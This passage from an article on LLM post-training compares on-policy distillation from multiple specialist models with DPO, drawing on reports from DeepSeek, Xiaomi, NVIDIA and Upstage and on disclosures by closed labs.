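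$$\hat A_t = \log\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} + \alpha\,\hat A_{\text{outcome}}$$

where $\pi_T$ is the specialist and $\hat A_{\text{outcome}}$ is an ordinary advantage, for example from GRPO. Suppose the specialist considers a token twice as likely as the student does, but the response turns out to be wrong. The first term is 0.69. If the GRPO advantage is −0.58 and $\alpha = 1$, the total is 0.11, so the token still becomes slightly more likely.

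DeepSeek used the same approach for its V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), distillation from more than ten specialists entirely replaced an earlier stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. Each specialist was trained with fine-tuning and then GRPO. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) identifies similar designs in Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a more recent example, merges four specialists after SFT.

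These recipes may have less need for a final DPO stage. Cohere added one to Command A partly to repair faults left by averaging the weights of several expert models. DeepSeek reports that distillation largely avoids the performance loss that often follows weight merging. Developers also increasingly use language models to grade qualities such as helpfulness during reinforcement learning, which gives them a way to train those qualities without DPO.

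### How the student learns from a specialist

Developers compute the distillation loss in different ways. The simplest method uses only the token that the student sampled. Suppose the student gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, while the specialist gives them 20%, 30% and 50%. The KL divergence is 0.27, but an estimate from one sampled token would be 0.92, 0 or −0.92, depending on the token.

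DeepSeek found that such noisy estimates often made training unstable, so it compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary. The extra precision may not always matter, since *MOPD* (2026) found that the sampled-token method performed about as well as one that used the most probable tokens, provided the teacher and student came from the same original model.

The reports also differ in the direction of the KL divergence. Xiaomi and DeepSeek average over the student's probabilities, so a token to which the student gives very little probability has little effect. If the specialist splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the student gives one of them only 0.01%, a gradient step of size 1 raises that token's score by about 0.001. *Micius-Flash* averages over the specialist's probabilities instead, and the same step would raise the score by about 0.5. To save memory, it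 tracks the specialist's 32 most probable tokens individually and combines the rest.

### How much of the specialists' ability carries over

The table gives scores before and after distillation for MiMo-V2-Flash and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). SWE-Bench Verified tests software repair, BrowseComp tests web research, and HLE is a set of difficult academic questions.

| Model | Benchmark | Student before | Teacher | Student after |
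|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | SWE-Bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | BrowseComp | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.1 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | SWE-Bench Verified | 65.8 | 72.5 | 71.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | BrowseComp | 31.0 | 51.0 | 44.4 |
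| Nemotron 3 Ultra | HLE | 25.6 | 32.1 | 26.7 |

The student nearly matched or slightly exceeded its teachers in competition mathematics and software repair, but other skills transferred less well. On the two Arena-Hard tests, MiMo's best available teacher was an earlier version of the student itself. Such a teacher's predictions initially match the student's on every token, so it can limit later changes but can't improve the student. The creative writing score fell by 3.9 points. A preference stage might have prevented that drop, though the hard prompts score rose by about as much without one.

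NVIDIA attributes the small gain on HLE to a limit of on-policy distillation. The teacher had been trained on a large set of DeepSeek V4 Pro solutions that the student hadn't seen. In on-policy distillation, a teacher can only evaluate what the student generates, so it can't easily pass on a line of reasoning that the student never generates. Offline DPO can at least include such reasoning in a chosen response.

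The teacher and student also need to be compatible. NVIDIA developed many of its specialists in parallel with the student, using different SFT data, and merging them directly worked poorly. A short round of SFT on the specialists' data before distillation raised the final BrowseComp score from 33.0 to 44.4. In *MOPD*, replacing a mathematics specialist with a stronger model of different origin lowered performance, and training collapsed after about 18 steps with the method based on the most probable tokens.

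Acikgoz and colleagues found a similar problem with smaller models. When they replaced an 8-billion-parameter teacher with a 32-billion-parameter one, their student's accuracy fell from 32.7% to 29.3%. This may be one reason developers train their own specialists from a shared starting point instead of using the strongest available model as the teacher.

The method is also sensitive to training length. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps during Super's distillation and then declined. The Lightning model had no MOPD stage.

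### Where comparisons remain

MOPD is not contrastive under the three conditions, because it can train on one response per prompt. NVIDIA did this for Nemotron 3 Ultra and found no benefit from sampling more responses per prompt. The loss raises the probability of some tokens and lowers that of others, but it doesn't compare two responses. Adding a GRPO term, as Xiaomi's formula allows, introduces that comparison.

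A specialist can also pass on preferences that it learned from comparisons. Let $\hat r_T$ be the specialist's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_T/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, measured against the SFT model. Then

$$-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\hat r_T(x,y)\big] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The right-hand side is the RLHF objective, with the specialist's implicit reward in place of a reward model. If a developer trained the specialist with DPO, the student would learn the preferences in the specialist's training pairs without training on those pairs itself. DPO may therefore have influenced a model even if the final stage of training didn't use it.

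Published descriptions of specialist models mostly indicate other training methods. DeepSeek trained its specialists with GRPO, which compares responses within a group. For tasks that a program can't check, DeepSeek also replaced conventional reward models, which output a single number, with the model being trained. That model judges responses against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers.

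For Nemotron 3 Ultra's chat specialist, NVIDIA used RLHF with a reward model that scores and ranks two responses together. A similar comparison could produce a preference pair, but NVIDIA turns the result into a reward for reinforcement learning. To prepare SFT data, NVIDIA also sampled several chat responses from another model and kept the one that a reward model rated highest.

The recipe for MiMo-V2-Flash is detailed, but it leaves open whether DPO influenced the model indirectly. Xiaomi generated the SFT responses with in-house specialized models, and if DPO shaped any of them, some of its effects could have reached MiMo-V2-Flash through the data.

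### Solar Open before and after the change

The South Korean company Upstage quickly changed its post-training recipe between two models. The first, from January 2026, had a contrastive stage. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), Upstage trained it with SFT, then reinforcement learning on about 200,000 reasoning prompts, then iterative DPO, which was meant to improve writing and safety and to reduce faults such as repetition.

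Upstage expected the KL penalty in DPO to protect the model's reasoning. The company also kept some of the earlier reasoning data in the mixture, which probably did more to protect it. The section on the DPO stage lists six kinds of data but doesn't give β, the learning rate or the number of pairs, so another team could follow the general plan but couldn't reproduce the run.

Six months later, Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) described a different recipe. Upstage trained a general model with SFT and reinforcement learning, then trained twelve specialists from it and merged them with MOPD. Four of the specialists covered instruction-following, human preference, safety and knowing when not to answer, so they replaced much of what DPO had done in the first model.

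Upstage trained each specialist with SFT, then with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The meaning of a verifiable reward is clear for mathematics but less clear for human preference, which no program can check directly. The reward for preference may have come from a model that compares responses. Upstage used no outcome reward in the final stage because it considered each specialist's reward already implicit in that specialist's probabilities, much as in the equation above.

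Comparing the two models can't show whether dropping DPO helped, because Solar Open 2 has more than twice as many parameters, a different architecture and different training data.

### Why DPO is seldom mentioned at the frontier

Lambert offers one explanation, as a set of hypotheses. He suggests that DPO can produce a solid model but that the very best one requires other methods, and that leading developers have enough engineers to run more complicated methods with higher peak performance. He thinks DPO remains useful for recipes that combine training data from many teacher models, as Olmo 3's does, but may add less to cleaner recipes.

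Lambert helped develop Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, so he knows this kind of recipe well. Some evidence fits his account. MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek V4 are large models whose detailed recipes include no DPO stage. NVIDIA combined DPO and BCO for Nemotron 3 in December 2025, but the main stages for Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026, were SFT, RLVR and MOPD.

Other evidence suggests DPO is still worth considering. Developers of Olmo 3, LFM2 and SmolLM3 used preference training in 2025, and AMD used DPO for Instella-MoE in September 2026. In Ai2's experiment on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, most of DPO's gain remained after later reinforcement learning. Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO performed about as well as GRPO, which suggests that any lower limit on DPO's performance comes from training on a fixed dataset rather than from the contrastive loss.

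Differences in what developers disclose make the pattern harder to interpret. If large companies used DPO without describing it, it would still appear mainly in smaller developers' reports.

Researchers may also know least about the qualities for which preference pairs seem most useful. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, Lambert (2026) lists character training, or how developers create a model's personality, among the questions that published research has largely neglected.

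### What closed laboratories disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic describe the training of their leading models in much more general terms. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes improvements in alignment to changes ranging from "the composition of our pre-training data to our grading during reinforcement learning". This confirms that the training included reinforcement learning, but the grading could have involved comparing responses or scoring each one separately.

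Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of the same model from June 2026, describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. The synthetic data could include preference pairs, demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, or documents for pretraining.

These descriptions give none of the seven items needed to reproduce a contrastive stage, not even the loss or the order of the stages. They don't show whether the recipe used DPO.

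OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published under the EU's AI Act, describes the types and quantities of training data and states that the model is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier one. The loss can't be determined from data types and quantities, because a developer can use the same conversations for SFT, turn them into preference pairs, or take only the prompts for reinforcement learning.

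Lambert says the latest GPT models use MOPD, but he cites no source in his slides. Even if he is right, OpenAI could have trained the specialist models with DPO, GRPO or both. Access to the final weights wouldn't show which, because different losses can produce nearly the same policy.
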